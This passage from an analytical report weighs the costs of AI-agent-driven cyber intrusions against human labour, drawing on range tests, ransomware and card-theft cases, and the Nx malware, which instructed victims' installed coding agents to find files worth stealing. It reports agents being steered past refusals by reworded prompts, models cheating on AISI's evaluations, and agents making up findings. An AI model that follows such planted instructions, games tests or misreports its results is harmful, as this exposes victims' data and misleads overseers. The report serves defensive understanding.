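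Development was the larger expense. It took one engineer a week, which is about $1,000 at $4,000 a month. That makes the first run expensive, but spread over a hundred runs it adds only $10 to each. The USB device is a poor match for commodity intrusion because somebody has to plug it in, but once the agent is on the network, its work is much the same however it got in.

### Professionals and agents on a live network

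*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several agents on a real network of about 8,000 machines, run by the computer science department of a large research university. The researchers gave them accounts with a student's permissions and asked them to find and report security flaws. The professionals received $2,000 each for about ten hours' work. In ARTEMIS, the researchers' own harness, a supervising model assigned tasks to up to eight sub-agents at once.

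The study's two best-known results, that ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals and that it cost $18 an hour, come from different versions. The version that came second overall, with 9 valid findings out of 11, used a mixture of models and cost $59 an hour, compared with $60 for a person. The $18 version came seventh, and 5 of its 11 findings were wrong.

The cost per valid finding gives a fairer comparison. Over the ten hours that counted, the cheaper version of ARTEMIS cost about $30 per valid finding and the better one about $66. The professionals made 69 valid findings, counting a flaw once for each person who found it, which comes to $87 per finding at $60 an hour. At a criminal's $25 an hour, equally skilled people would have cost $36 per finding, less than the better version of ARTEMIS. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whose wages are used, although models have also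 improved a great deal since then.

ARTEMIS and the professionals also made different mistakes. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that ARTEMIS missed because reaching it required a graphical interface. ARTEMIS got into an old server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers would not load it. ARTEMIS also sometimes reported failed logins as successful, because it was sent back to the login page with a normal-looking reply.

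The best professionals tended to use a flaw to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS usually reported it and moved on. Getting further in is most of an affiliate's job, so the study is a weaker test of post-exploitation than one would expect from its setting. The scoring also rewarded technically difficult findings, which a profit-seeking intruder has no reason to prefer. All ten professionals found at least one flaw that gave them administrator-level control of a system, even though the university scanned for vulnerabilities every month and had strict rules on updates. About ten hours of competent human work was enough to find such a flaw on a network that large, which fits the view that skill was already affordable.

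### A few dollars for a chosen target

The cheapest successes come from a study that the cloud security company Wiz and the AI security lab Irregular published in January 2026. Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved nine of ten laboratory challenges modelled on real, valuable flaws. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* gives the expected cost per success, which includes the cost of failed attempts.

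For most challenges that cost was under $1, according to SC Media, and for those that needed several runs it was $1 to $10. On three challenges the agents succeeded only 30–60% of the time, at about $2 a run, which works out by the formula to $3 to $7 per success. The researchers regard these challenges as solved, because a few repeats cost little and are unlikely to set off an alarm.

In *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business*, Goldman (2026) compares the total of under $50 with nearly $100,000 for human researchers who look for flaws before criminals do. Companies usually pay such researchers according to how serious a flaw is, so the $100,000 is a poor guide to how many hours the work takes, and an even poorer guide to what a criminal would pay for those hours.

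The agents also had help that an intruder might not be able to give. Somebody had chosen the target for them, and they could tell they had succeeded when they found a hidden marker. When the agents had to choose their own targets within a wide area, their performance fell and, Goldman reports, costs doubled. CTech's *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets* describes the decline as sharp. The doubled cost is still only a few dollars, so the lower success rate matters more. The flaws were mostly in websites, so the study is better evidence about getting in, which is the broker's job, than about what an affiliate does afterwards.

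### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has repeatedly tested AI agents on whole intrusions, using simulated networks called cyber ranges. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The main range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

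No model had finished the range before April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview then finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

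Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, calculated from the April results that a human expert would still do the job more cheaply, quickly and reliably. The cost comparison depends on the expert's pay. Twenty hours of work cost about $1,200 at an American tester's salary and $500 for a criminal earning $25 an hour. An agent that succeeds 3 times in 10 costs less per success than the American only if each run costs less than $360, and less than the criminal only if each run costs less than $150. If the agent succeeds 6 times in 10, both limits double.

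By the end of the year AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI did not plant a way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never did.

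*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five hours in the headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50.

Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against harmful hacking. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it. And as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login, but the error effectively gave them a foothold. This would be a serious flaw in an ordinary break-in test, but it is close to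 the right starting point for testing post-exploitation, because an affiliate buys a foothold anyway.

Because all twelve runs succeeded, $168 is also a reasonable estimate of the price per success. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, which would raise the price to about $215. Supervision could add more, although AISI's models worked without human help. Running the model therefore cost much less than the $1,000 of labour it would replace, on a network harder to take over than those of most small companies.

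| Test | Starting position | Defenders | Human help | Success | Model cost | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happe and Cito, simulated company | Inside the network | No security team | None | Took over user accounts | – | – |
| Palisade Research, demonstration | USB device | None reported | None during a run | Explored, copied data and spread; no rate given | Under $1 a run | – |
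| Lin and colleagues, live university network | Student's account | IT staff let flagged actions through | An observer who could stop the agent | 9 of 11 findings valid, or 6 of 11 for the cheaper version | $59 or $18 an hour | Ten professionals, at about $60 an hour |
| Irregular and Wiz, web challenges | Outside a chosen target | None reported | Choice of target | 9 of 10 challenges | Mostly under $1 per success, up to $10 | Nearly $100,000 in payments to researchers |
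| AISI, The Last Ones | Inside the network | None | None | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 (Mythos Preview) | – | About 20 hours |
| AISI, Zero Energy | Extra internal access, no login | Automated controls, no security team | None | 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Median $168 | – |

### What defenders would change

None of the tests in the table had people trying to stop the agent. Lin and colleagues note that the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. On The Last Ones, setting off alerts did not count against an agent. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, and Sperisen and colleagues at RAND called for such tests after their retest.

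Some evidence suggests that agents are improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at attacking. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the model's average scores on separate sets of challenges. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evasion, it scored 52%, up from 51%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is consistent with the Zero Energy result, because a range can follow many standard defensive practices and still fall short of what Irregular calls fully hardened.

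Having to avoid detection could make each success much more expensive. On Zero Energy, a $439 login plus $168 for the model would make each success cost $607. Suppose a defended version had three points at which the agent had to avoid detection, with a 52% chance of doing so at each, and that getting caught once ended the attempt. Only 14% of attempts would then succeed, and each success would cost about $4,300, seven times as much. That would still be less than the $7,200 for a human intruder, whose success rate already allows for getting caught. This estimate is rough because the 52% is a score on isolated challenges, not a probability of escaping a security team, so the true figure could be very different.

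Alias Robotics tested attacking agents against an automated defender that closed off connections and changed the network's rules during the attack. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, and that the defender stopped every attack in several military-grade configurations. But Alias Robotics develops the technology it is praising, and at the top of that range attackers still succeeded more than half the time. The perfect results also come from networks unlike an ordinary office's. The experiment supports the idea that a defender who acts during the attack can make a large difference, but it provides too little evidence to estimate that difference for a company like the one that makes kitchen fittings.

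For that company, the missing security team is realistic, and Zero Energy's automated controls may be better than its own. If an agent started when the IT staff left at six on a Friday, the median run would end at about half past nine on Saturday morning for GPT-6.2 Astra and by Sunday lunchtime for GPT-6 Astra, both long before anybody came back to work.

### Unfamiliar systems and wasted footholds

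Real networks contain old software, badly documented changes and programs that only one company uses. Agents do best with flaws that somebody has already described. *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a publicly known flaw and wrote code to exploit it without looking anything up, using only standard open-source tools. That ability should also work against companies that install updates late.

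ARTEMIS had more trouble finding flaws than exploiting them. Lin and colleagues gave it hints of varying strength about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. It found each of them at least once, but often needed quite specific hints. The Astra models seem to have overcome this limit on Zero Energy. Thesis9 reports that they formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. But Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so it offered fewer ways in as well as less to explore.

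Test scores can also include successes that would not work outside the test. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This cheating would matter to an intruder only if it relied on a shortcut that exists only in the test environment.

Test networks reproduce the cost of failure least well. A researcher can restart a test network after a noisy failure, whereas an intruder may lose the foothold. This risk changes how much is worth spending on each run. AISI found that each doubling of the amount of text a model may process adds roughly the same number of percentage points to its success rate. Suppose a $10 run succeeds 20% of the time, each doubling adds 10 points, and every failure wastes a $439 login.

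| Model cost per run | Success rate | Model cost per success | With the logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20% | $50 | $2,245 |
| $40 | 40% | $100 | $1,198 |
| $160 | 60% | $267 | $998 |
| $640 | 80% | $800 | $1,349 |

The $10 run looks best in a test that counts only the model's bill, but an intruder who loses a login with each failure does better to spend $160. Cheap demonstrations such as Palisade's therefore probably understate what a sensible intruder would spend on the model. They don't overstate the savings by much, though, because even $267 per success is small compared with a week's wages for each attempt.

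### Whether criminals can get the tested models

A criminal can't simply buy what AISI tested. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and keeps a more permissive version for security professionals it has approved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal at the start of a run costs the intruder almost nothing, but one that comes halfway through wastes the money already spent and may leave an unfinished intrusion for the target to discover.

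Open-weight models avoid this problem but are less capable. AISI found that they trailed closed models by 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months in 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that they are much cheaper to run. At the current gap, a downloadable model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027. AISI warns that open models may not repeat the recent jumps so quickly. Its joint assessment in July found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, trailed the leading American models.

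An intruder doesn't need a model that good to take over the fittings company. The company's network is more like The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended test network, than Zero Energy, and Mythos Preview could already complete The Last Ones in April. On the same assumption, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would have become available between August and November 2026.

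## What agents have done in real intrusions

Researchers who test an agent choose its target, give it a starting point and pay for its failed attempts. Criminals have to do all of this on their own, against targets that may defend themselves. Since August 2025, investigators have described several break-ins for profit in which an agent running on the intruder's own equipment did much of the technical work. People usually still chose the victims, and in the best-documented ransomware case they also broke in and encrypted the data.

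### From entry to extortion

In its August 2025 threat intelligence report, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal set the objectives and supplied a file of preferred methods. The agent looked for exposed systems, helped break into networks, collected passwords and stole data. The criminal then threatened to publish the data rather than encrypting it, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000.

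The agent also worked on the extortion, going through stolen financial records to suggest how much a victim could pay and drafting the ransom notes. Reading a company's accounts can take a person hours. A better idea of what the victim can afford might also raise the average payment, which post-exploitation alone would hardly change.

Anthropic knew this because the requests passed through its systems. A model provider gets an unusually complete record of what its agent did, but sees little of what happens afterwards. The published account gives the sums demanded but not what the victims paid, if anything, so the case shows that one person could threaten 17 organisations, but not whether it was profitable.

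The attack that the security company Sysdig named JADEPUFFER involved even less human work, at least while it was running. Velasco (2026), in *Researchers Uncover First Fully Agentic AI Ransomware Attack*, reports that Sysdig considers it a complete extortion operation run by a language model. The agent got in through a flaw in a framework for building software on language models, then searched for passwords and keys that would open other systems. When an attempt to create an administrator account failed, the agent tried a different approach and had the account 31 seconds later, without human help.

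That recovery illustrates the loop that makes agents useful after a break-in, but one small correction is little evidence of how many hours of labour the agent saved. "End-to-end" also describes only the attack itself. Somebody presumably built the agent, gave it a purpose and arranged a way to receive the money.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude also made things up, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery.

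This was espionage rather than commodity crime. Spies choose victims for their information and don't need to be paid by them. But if an affiliate's hours fell by the same proportion, the middle estimate of $1,000 in labour per attempt would fall to $100 to $200, plus the cost of the model. The saving would be smaller if the affiliate had to spend much time checking the agent's claims.

### Aur0ra

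The closest match to the fittings company comes from the group behind Aur0ra, ransomware that some investigators spell Aurora. Human attackers got into the victims' networks, then gave agents the logins and an objective. The agents explored, looked for passwords in shared folders, documents and backups, and moved from machine to machine with little human input. The human attackers then deployed the ransomware themselves. According to Markovic, Sophos found that agents gained control of the account system in some networks, and three of those victims later appeared on Aur0ra's leak site.

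The instructions suggest that the operators knew the job well. They told an agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and try something quieter, and they asked it to find the backup servers. A novice might not know that guessing passwords could set off an alarm or that the backups mattered so much.

The agents also needed a lot of correction. Gambit Security studied six weeks of session logs from the same operation. According to OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks*, the logs showed an operator using Cursor, a commercial coding assistant, against ten organisations between 8 April and 21 May 2026. Reuters reported at least seven confirmed breaches. UVCyber (2026) reports Gambit's finding that most of the agent's commands failed at first. The operator sometimes gave the agent a broad objective, sometimes named a specific tool, and often just picked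 one of the next steps it suggested.

A high failure rate matters less for an agent than for a person, because the agent can try again within seconds and doesn't get tired. However, each failure gives the victim another chance to notice the attack. Agents could evidently fail quite often in these networks without being stopped, which supports the earlier suspicion that a clumsy agent is good enough against a company whose network nobody is monitoring.

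It is less clear how much the operator depended on the agent. CloudSEK (2026), a threat intelligence company, analysed what appears to be the same exposed server. It found more than 20 compromised organisations in nine countries, and the operator had control of the account system or an interactive login at 17 of them. The operator followed the same sequence every time, had rewritten some attack tools and kept a private collection of others.

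CloudSEK dates the operator's use of Cursor for planning to the last weeks of a record that runs from April to July, but Gambit's logs start in early April. The two companies may be describing different uses of the assistant. If CloudSEK's dating is right, though, the operator probably broke into many of these networks without much help from AI and then used it to speed up a routine that already worked.

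Aur0ra also made money, which is unclear for most of the other cases. CloudSEK and the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs identified two confirmed ransom payments to the group and two probable ones. A wallet used in one negotiation held 7 bitcoin, which CloudSEK thinks came from several victims. The payments don't show whether the group would have succeeded without agents.

### How to tell that an agent was there

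Investigators who have only the victim's machines can see the commands that arrived but have to infer who or what wrote them. After an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into a group of schools in the UK, the security company Bitdefender inferred from the commands that a model had been involved, but it never saw the model.

Baciu bases the inference partly on timing. On 13 September the intruder ran a command, repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later, changed one part of it after another 49 seconds, and rewrote it completely for a different tool 47 seconds after that. A person would probably need longer for the rewrite than for the small change. Across nine retries, the delay stayed between 40 and 101 seconds regardless of how much had changed, but starting a new task took minutes. Woollacott (2026) writes in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*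 that a person probably picked the objectives, and an agent ran the commands, interpreted the results and retried whatever had failed.

The errors also suggest that the intruder used a model. One request to the schools' backup software didn't match the manufacturer's documentation, a mistake that Baciu considers typical of writing from memory. The intruder left numbered versions of the same script and output with its own labels. The work suited a model well. To reach other schools, the intruder linked separate account systems so that accounts from one would work in another. One wrong detail stops such a link from working, but the error message usually helps to find it.

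The pace of the retries was much closer to a person's than an agent's, so speed alone would not have revealed an agent. Delays of 40 to 101 seconds amount to between 36 and 90 commands an hour, and the CrowdStrike executive quoted earlier put human attackers at dozens an hour and agents at about 1,500. A person may have been copying text between the network and a chatbot, which Baciu says Bitdefender can't rule out. An experienced intruder may instead have prepared several versions in advance, but the wrong details in the backup request make this less likely, since a prepared script would probably have been tested. If the affiliate was using a chatbot, it still saved them some thinking, but they had to be present for every command.

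The style of the code is weaker evidence than the timing. Sysdig treated JADEPUFFER's "self-narrating" code, full of comments that explain each step, as a sign that a model was behind the attack. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* describes a ransomware case with similar comments. It concludes that AI had possibly written the tools but that a person was running the operation, and it calls even this evidence circumstantial. Comments can show that a model wrote a script, but not whether an agent was working alone or a person had asked a chatbot for the script earlier. Sysdig's conclusion is stronger because Sysdig also saw the attack adapt within 31 seconds.

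(The ransomware in Sophos' case encrypted its own ransom note, so the victim couldn't read the demand. If AI did write it, this is the costliest error in any of these cases, because a victim who can't find out whom to pay is unlikely to pay.)

An intruder's own server provides much better evidence, since it may hold the agent's logs, the intruder's instructions and the stolen data. Investigators still have to check whether the agent's reports are true. When Gambit reconstructed a campaign against online shops from such a server, it compared the agents' reports with the stolen data and with card-stealing code still running on victims' websites. It trusted the remaining reports because those it could check were accurate.

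### Fifty dollars a breach

That campaign, which Gambit reported in September 2026, led to the best-known price for an AI-run intrusion. The attacker had used Cairn, an open-source program that gives several agents a shared goal and a shared record of their findings. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) describes how the security company NorForge then searched the internet for other Cairn control panels that operators had left open. NorForge found more than 20 that were probably criminal. Fourteen of these panels, which held over 1,100 attack projects in total, seemed to belong to one Chinese-speaking group.

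Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report, says a single hacker used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 shopping and company websites from 25 September and broke into more than 100. The hacker gave the agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. NorForge's researcher estimated that the models, apparently DeepSeek and Claude Code, had cost about $5,000, or roughly $50 per success.

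The $50 includes the cost of the failed attempts, which were about eleven in every twelve. By comparison, a person earning $25 an hour who spent only two hours on each of the 1,200 sites would cost $60,000, or about $600 per success at the same success rate. Forlini quotes Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, who cites the $50 as evidence that AI "fundamentally changes the economics of exploitation".

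He is probably right about breaking in. But the $50 pays only for entry, and a company's website is often separate from the network where it keeps its files and backups. SharkNinja, one of the victims, told Reuters that the hacker had reached a standalone site with only product support information. Deere, another victim, had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and Cummins was investigating a site run by an outside supplier. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Snorre thinks the group wanted lasting access to shops' payment systems so that it could make money from them later. If so, most of the income and some of the work were still to come.

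The $5,000 price also leaves out servers, the operator's time and the cost of finding suitable targets, including building a system to automate the search. The group apparently had such a system, since its instructions described shops where a program had already checked that customers could place orders.

If each of these break-ins gave an affiliate a usable foothold in an office network, which is a generous assumption, the footholds needed for one ransom would cost about $900. That covers about 18 footholds, based on the chances of success in the earlier example. Post-exploitation labour, tools and overheads, at $1,800 per attempt, would add about $32,000, so entry would make up less than 3% of the total.

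Cheap entry would still help attackers by replacing the $670 that the middle estimate allows for access, which would reduce the smallest worthwhile ransom from $55,000 to about $41,000. If post-exploitation labour were free as well, that ransom would fall to about $19,000. The two savings therefore matter most together, but the campaign provides evidence for only one of them.

*AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reports that completed scans in the campaign Gambit investigated cost an average of $25.46 each, ranging from about $3 to $79, according to the operator's own review. That average includes companies the agents attacked but didn't get into. Sela estimates that the whole campaign cost between $12,000 and $18,000 in model fees. If the only successes were the 27 companies Gambit counted for six days in September, each cost between $440 and $670. The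 true figure is lower, because the attacks began in July and Gambit believes they affected at least tens of other companies. With 60 successes, it would be $200 to $300, still several times NorForge's estimate.

This operator did more than break in. Gambit found details of at least 600,000 unexpired credit cards, taken from two companies, and code for stealing more on five companies' websites. Card thieves can get the data they want from a shop's website, so they have much less to do after breaking in than ransomware affiliates. Agents may therefore change the economics of card theft sooner than those of ransomware.

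The agents also did damage that nobody seems to have intended. In one case, an agent's routine for cleaning up after itself destroyed the victim's data. This was a serious mistake for a card thief, who wants the shop to stay open and unaware of the theft. It would be worse for a ransomware affiliate, because a victim has little reason to pay for files that no longer exist.

### The claim that AI was linked to 84% of ransomware attacks

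The individual cases can't show how common agents are, and a figure that circulated in October 2026 doesn't settle the question either. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* gives neither the report's name nor its counting method in the headline, so it is unclear whether "linked" means that an agent ran the attack, that a model drafted a phishing email or that the victim downloaded a fake chatbot. Until somebody can match the figure to a definition and a set of cases, it can't be used to estimate how often agents do post-exploitation.

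The number of intrusions found to involve AI can depend heavily on what counts as involvement. Sophos reviewed its own cases from the year to 29 June 2026, 86 of which its staff had tagged for AI involvement. In 25 of these, programmers' ordinary AI tools had triggered an alarm, and another 27 only contained an AI-related word. Sophos added four cases that its analysts had found in other ways to the remaining 34, for a total of 38.

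| What counts as an "AI case" | Cases |
|---|---|
| Staff tagged it for AI | 86 |
| Attackers really did use AI, or exploit people's interest in it | 38, including the four added |
| Attackers used AI as a tool | 3 |
| An agent ran the intrusion with minimal human involvement | None confirmed |

Most of the 38 were attempts to trick people into installing malware by giving it the name of a popular AI product. All 38 could accurately be described as "AI-linked", but most involved no AI beyond the product name.

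However, Sophos' review doesn't prove that agents were absent. The tags missed all three cases in which attackers used AI as a tool, which were among the four that analysts had found separately. The review also covers the months in which Aur0ra's operator was using Cursor, and the operator's own files later showed what the agents had done. A victim's security software can record an agent's commands without showing that they came from an agent. Sophos also didn't say how many cases it had handled in total, so its figures don't give a percentage to compare with the 84%.

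Baciu mentions an earlier Bitdefender study in which 84% of serious attacks involved legitimate tools already on the victim's machines. The match with the other 84% is a coincidence, and this figure has nothing to do with AI, but it shows why a link is weak evidence. Most intruders use such tools, and nobody would conclude that the tools carried out the attacks.

### How much work people still did

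| Case | Who chose the victims | Who got in | The agent's part | What went wrong | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's extortion case | The criminal, helped by the agent's searches | The agent, under direction | Entry to ransom note | – | – |
| JADEPUFFER | – | The agent | Entry and the stages after it | A failed step, corrected in 31 seconds | – |
| Aur0ra | People | People | Exploration, passwords, lateral movement | Most commands failed at first | – |
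| 3AM | Apparently a person | Apparently a person | Probably repetitive work inside the network | Details that didn't match the software | – |
| Gambit's card thief | A person | Agents | Finding flaws, entry, much of the theft | Clean-up destroyed a victim's data | $12,000–18,000 in total |
| Campaign of 25 September | A person, largely by automation | Agents | Finding flaws and entry | About 11 in 12 attempts failed | About $5,000 in total |

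The card thief Gambit described provides the best measure of how much human work remained. The thief typed 1,951 prompts in 260 sessions with the agent that coordinated the campaign. Most were short instructions to start an attack or take the next step. If the thief took two minutes to read each result and type the next prompt, the total was about 65 hours, worth $1,600 at an intruder's rate of $25 an hour. Spread over only the 27 companies that Gambit counted, this is less than two and a half hours each.

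By comparison, one of the operator's three programs, which only looked for flaws, ran for 633 hours in nine days of August. An hour of an agent's time doesn't replace an hour of a person's, since agents often repeat themselves or try things that an expert would skip. But a person working alone could not have examined 138 systems nearly as thoroughly in those nine days. The agents probably saved a lot of human work, even if the estimate of 65 hours is several times too low.

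It is still uncertain how much work agents save ransomware operators. Aur0ra's agents took over the most laborious stages, but an operator had to follow their work closely enough to choose the next step and tell them to be quieter. The 3AM affiliate may have had to approve or copy every command. CloudSEK's record could help settle this, because it has timestamps and, by CloudSEK's dating, covers a period before the operator started planning with AI. Comparing how long the operator took to gain control of similar networks before and after that change would be much better evidence than a vendor's estimate of how long a person would have needed.

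Sophos (2026) thinks the main change so far is speed. Its chief technology officer, John Peterson, says attackers still need to get in, move between systems and copy data out through channels that defenders can observe. If he is right, a skilled affiliate gains mainly by attacking more companies in the same time.

### Whether the operators were novices

The Aur0ra affiliate wrote attack tools and was no novice, and a state backed the espionage group. The extortionist whom Anthropic banned could at least specify preferred methods. The skill of Gambit's card thief is harder to judge. Many of the thief's prompts were vague, including one that asked whether a report contained anything worth doing. Others show some experience. In one, the thief asked whether the card-stealing code would stand out on the page.

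The clearest example of a novice is still the attacker described earlier who breached 14 companies but apparently made no money. With so few cases, the lack of profit could be chance, but it fits the view that agents have made it easier for beginners to break in without teaching them how to make money from it.

Investigators can also no longer reliably judge an attacker's skill by the sophistication of the attack. NorForge's researcher told Reuters that one attack was "not script kiddie stuff". The agents found nothing wrong with a big company's main application, then searched for related systems, discovered a control panel and spent hours working out how to exploit a subtle weakness in it. A few years ago such an attack would have been good evidence of an expert, but now it shows that the agents were capable, and the person behind them may have contributed only a list of websites and a short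 paragraph.

### Why we know about these cases

Investigators learned about Aur0ra, the card thief and the September campaign because criminals left a server or control panel open to anyone who found it. Careful operators rarely do this. Snorre makes this point about spies, but it applies to professional criminals too. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless criminals, and the most profitable users of agents may be missing.

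Model providers see a different selection of cases. Like Anthropic's data on the 832 banned accounts, it leaves out people who run open-weight models themselves. Criminals also move between models, so a provider may see only part of a crime. Aur0ra's operators used Anthropic's models almost exclusively at first, then added models from xAI, Moonshot and Cursor as they turned from building tools to carrying out intrusions. The card thief used an older Claude model to coordinate the campaign after newer ones had refused, and used Chinese open-weight models for much of the rest of the work.

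Almost everyone who publishes these cases also sells security products or AI models. A company gets more attention for the first attack of its kind than for the fiftieth, and both Sysdig and Bitdefender presented their cases as firsts. In July 2026 Sophos called AI an "operational force multiplier", although its review of cases up to the end of June confirmed none in which an agent ran the intrusion. The first statement is much easier to put in a headline, but both can be true because AI can speed up a human attacker.

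This doesn't mean that the companies invented anything. The most credible parts of their reports make the story less exciting, such as Bitdefender's admission that it never saw a model and Sophos' finding that most of its AI cases were fake software. Gambit and NorForge had the attackers' own records, and Reuters independently identified victims, several of whom confirmed that something had happened.

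Journalists choose cases for their own reasons, and Reuters named Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins because readers know them. Two smaller businesses also confirmed that the hacker had compromised them, but most of the other victims never replied. If an agent broke into the fittings company, the company might tell its insurer and customers, but it probably wouldn't know that the intruder had used an agent.

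## Intruders who use the agents already installed on a victim's computer

The agents in those cases ran on the intruders' own equipment. An intruder could instead use an agent the victim already has, such as the one on the programmer's laptop at the fittings company.

### What the intruder saves

The saving on model fees is the easiest to price. In the middle estimate, an attempt costs $1,470 before any post-exploitation labour. If the attacker runs their own agent for $168, which is what GPT-6.2 Astra cost on the Zero Energy test network, the smallest worthwhile ransom is about $37,000. Using the victim's agent for free lowers it to about $33,000. Comparing the free agent with the $1,000 that a person's labour costs would overstate the saving, because an intruder who can direct somebody else's agent could also direct their own.

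The victim's account may be worth more to an intruder than the fees it saves. A provider can ban an intruder's own account halfway through a break-in, but the fittings company's account belongs to a paying customer with a normal history, which may make a ban less likely. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled this year. But those prices also give the intruder a reason to copy the login and sell it instead of using the agent on the victim's computer.

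An intruder who uses an installed agent also needs to bring in fewer new tools. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) compares this to the old practice of using trusted programs already on the victim's machine, and adds that an agent can adapt its search for valuable files to the computer it is on. The intruder still needs a way to instruct the agent, which usually means first getting malicious code or a malicious add-on onto the computer.

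### Why it can look like ordinary work

On a normal day, a programmer's agent may open hundreds of files, run commands and send text to its provider. An intruder can instruct the same agent to do similar things under the employee's name, so security software that looks for unfamiliar programs may find nothing wrong. Google Cloud says files in a programming project can also trigger commands during routine work, such as opening the project. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a criminal group that hides malware in coding agents' project folders, where it blends into developers' "noise".

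An intruder's use of an installed agent can still look unusual. A coding agent, for example, has little reason to look for cryptocurrency wallets. Many agents also keep a history of their sessions, so investigators may find the intruder's instructions in plain language, whereas someone typing commands by hand rarely leaves an explanation of what they were trying to do.

### The Nx attack

In August 2025 an attacker stole the token needed to publish Nx, a set of software-building tools that programmers download millions of times a week. The attacker then released versions containing malicious code, which ran on the computers of people who installed them. StepSecurity calls the attack the first known case of malware using developers' AI agents.

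The code ran an ordinary script that copied secrets from the places where developers usually keep them, including access tokens, which let a program into an account without a password. It also looked for agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and told any it found to list files that might be worth stealing. It then published the results on the victims' GitHub accounts, where anyone could download them.

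Two security companies analysed what leaked. GitGuardian (2025) found that 33% of the affected systems had at least one AI client installed. The malware tried to use agents on 366 systems, and the agent wrote the list on 95 of them. That is 26% of the systems where the malware tried, but only about 9% of all 1,079 systems in the analysis.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, which used a different sample, found agents on about half of the victims' computers but a similar success rate. The agents helped to extract data in under a quarter of cases. Many agents that followed their instructions still found nothing useful, because they searched only Nx's own folder and listed the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

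GitGuardian suggests that many of the agents refused, and some said they would not help to collect passwords. But refusals probably explain only a minority of the failures. Claude refused almost a quarter of the time and Gemini less often. If every agent had refused as often as Claude, refusals would account for about 90 of GitGuardian's 271 failures. Wiz also found other causes of failure. Some agents had no credit or a faulty login, some needed an approval that nobody gave, and default settings kept almost a quarter of Gemini's runs from searching outside their assigned folders.

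The attacker rewrote the instructions at least twice during the attack, and the wording affected how often the agents complied, so refusals are an unreliable defence. Paul McCarty, a researcher whom Okta interviewed, found in his own tests that agents sometimes ignored their guardrails altogether.

The agents also found few of the stolen secrets. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files that leaked through the agents' searches, compared with more than 2,000 secrets in the whole first phase of the attack. The ordinary script therefore collected at least 95% of the secrets.

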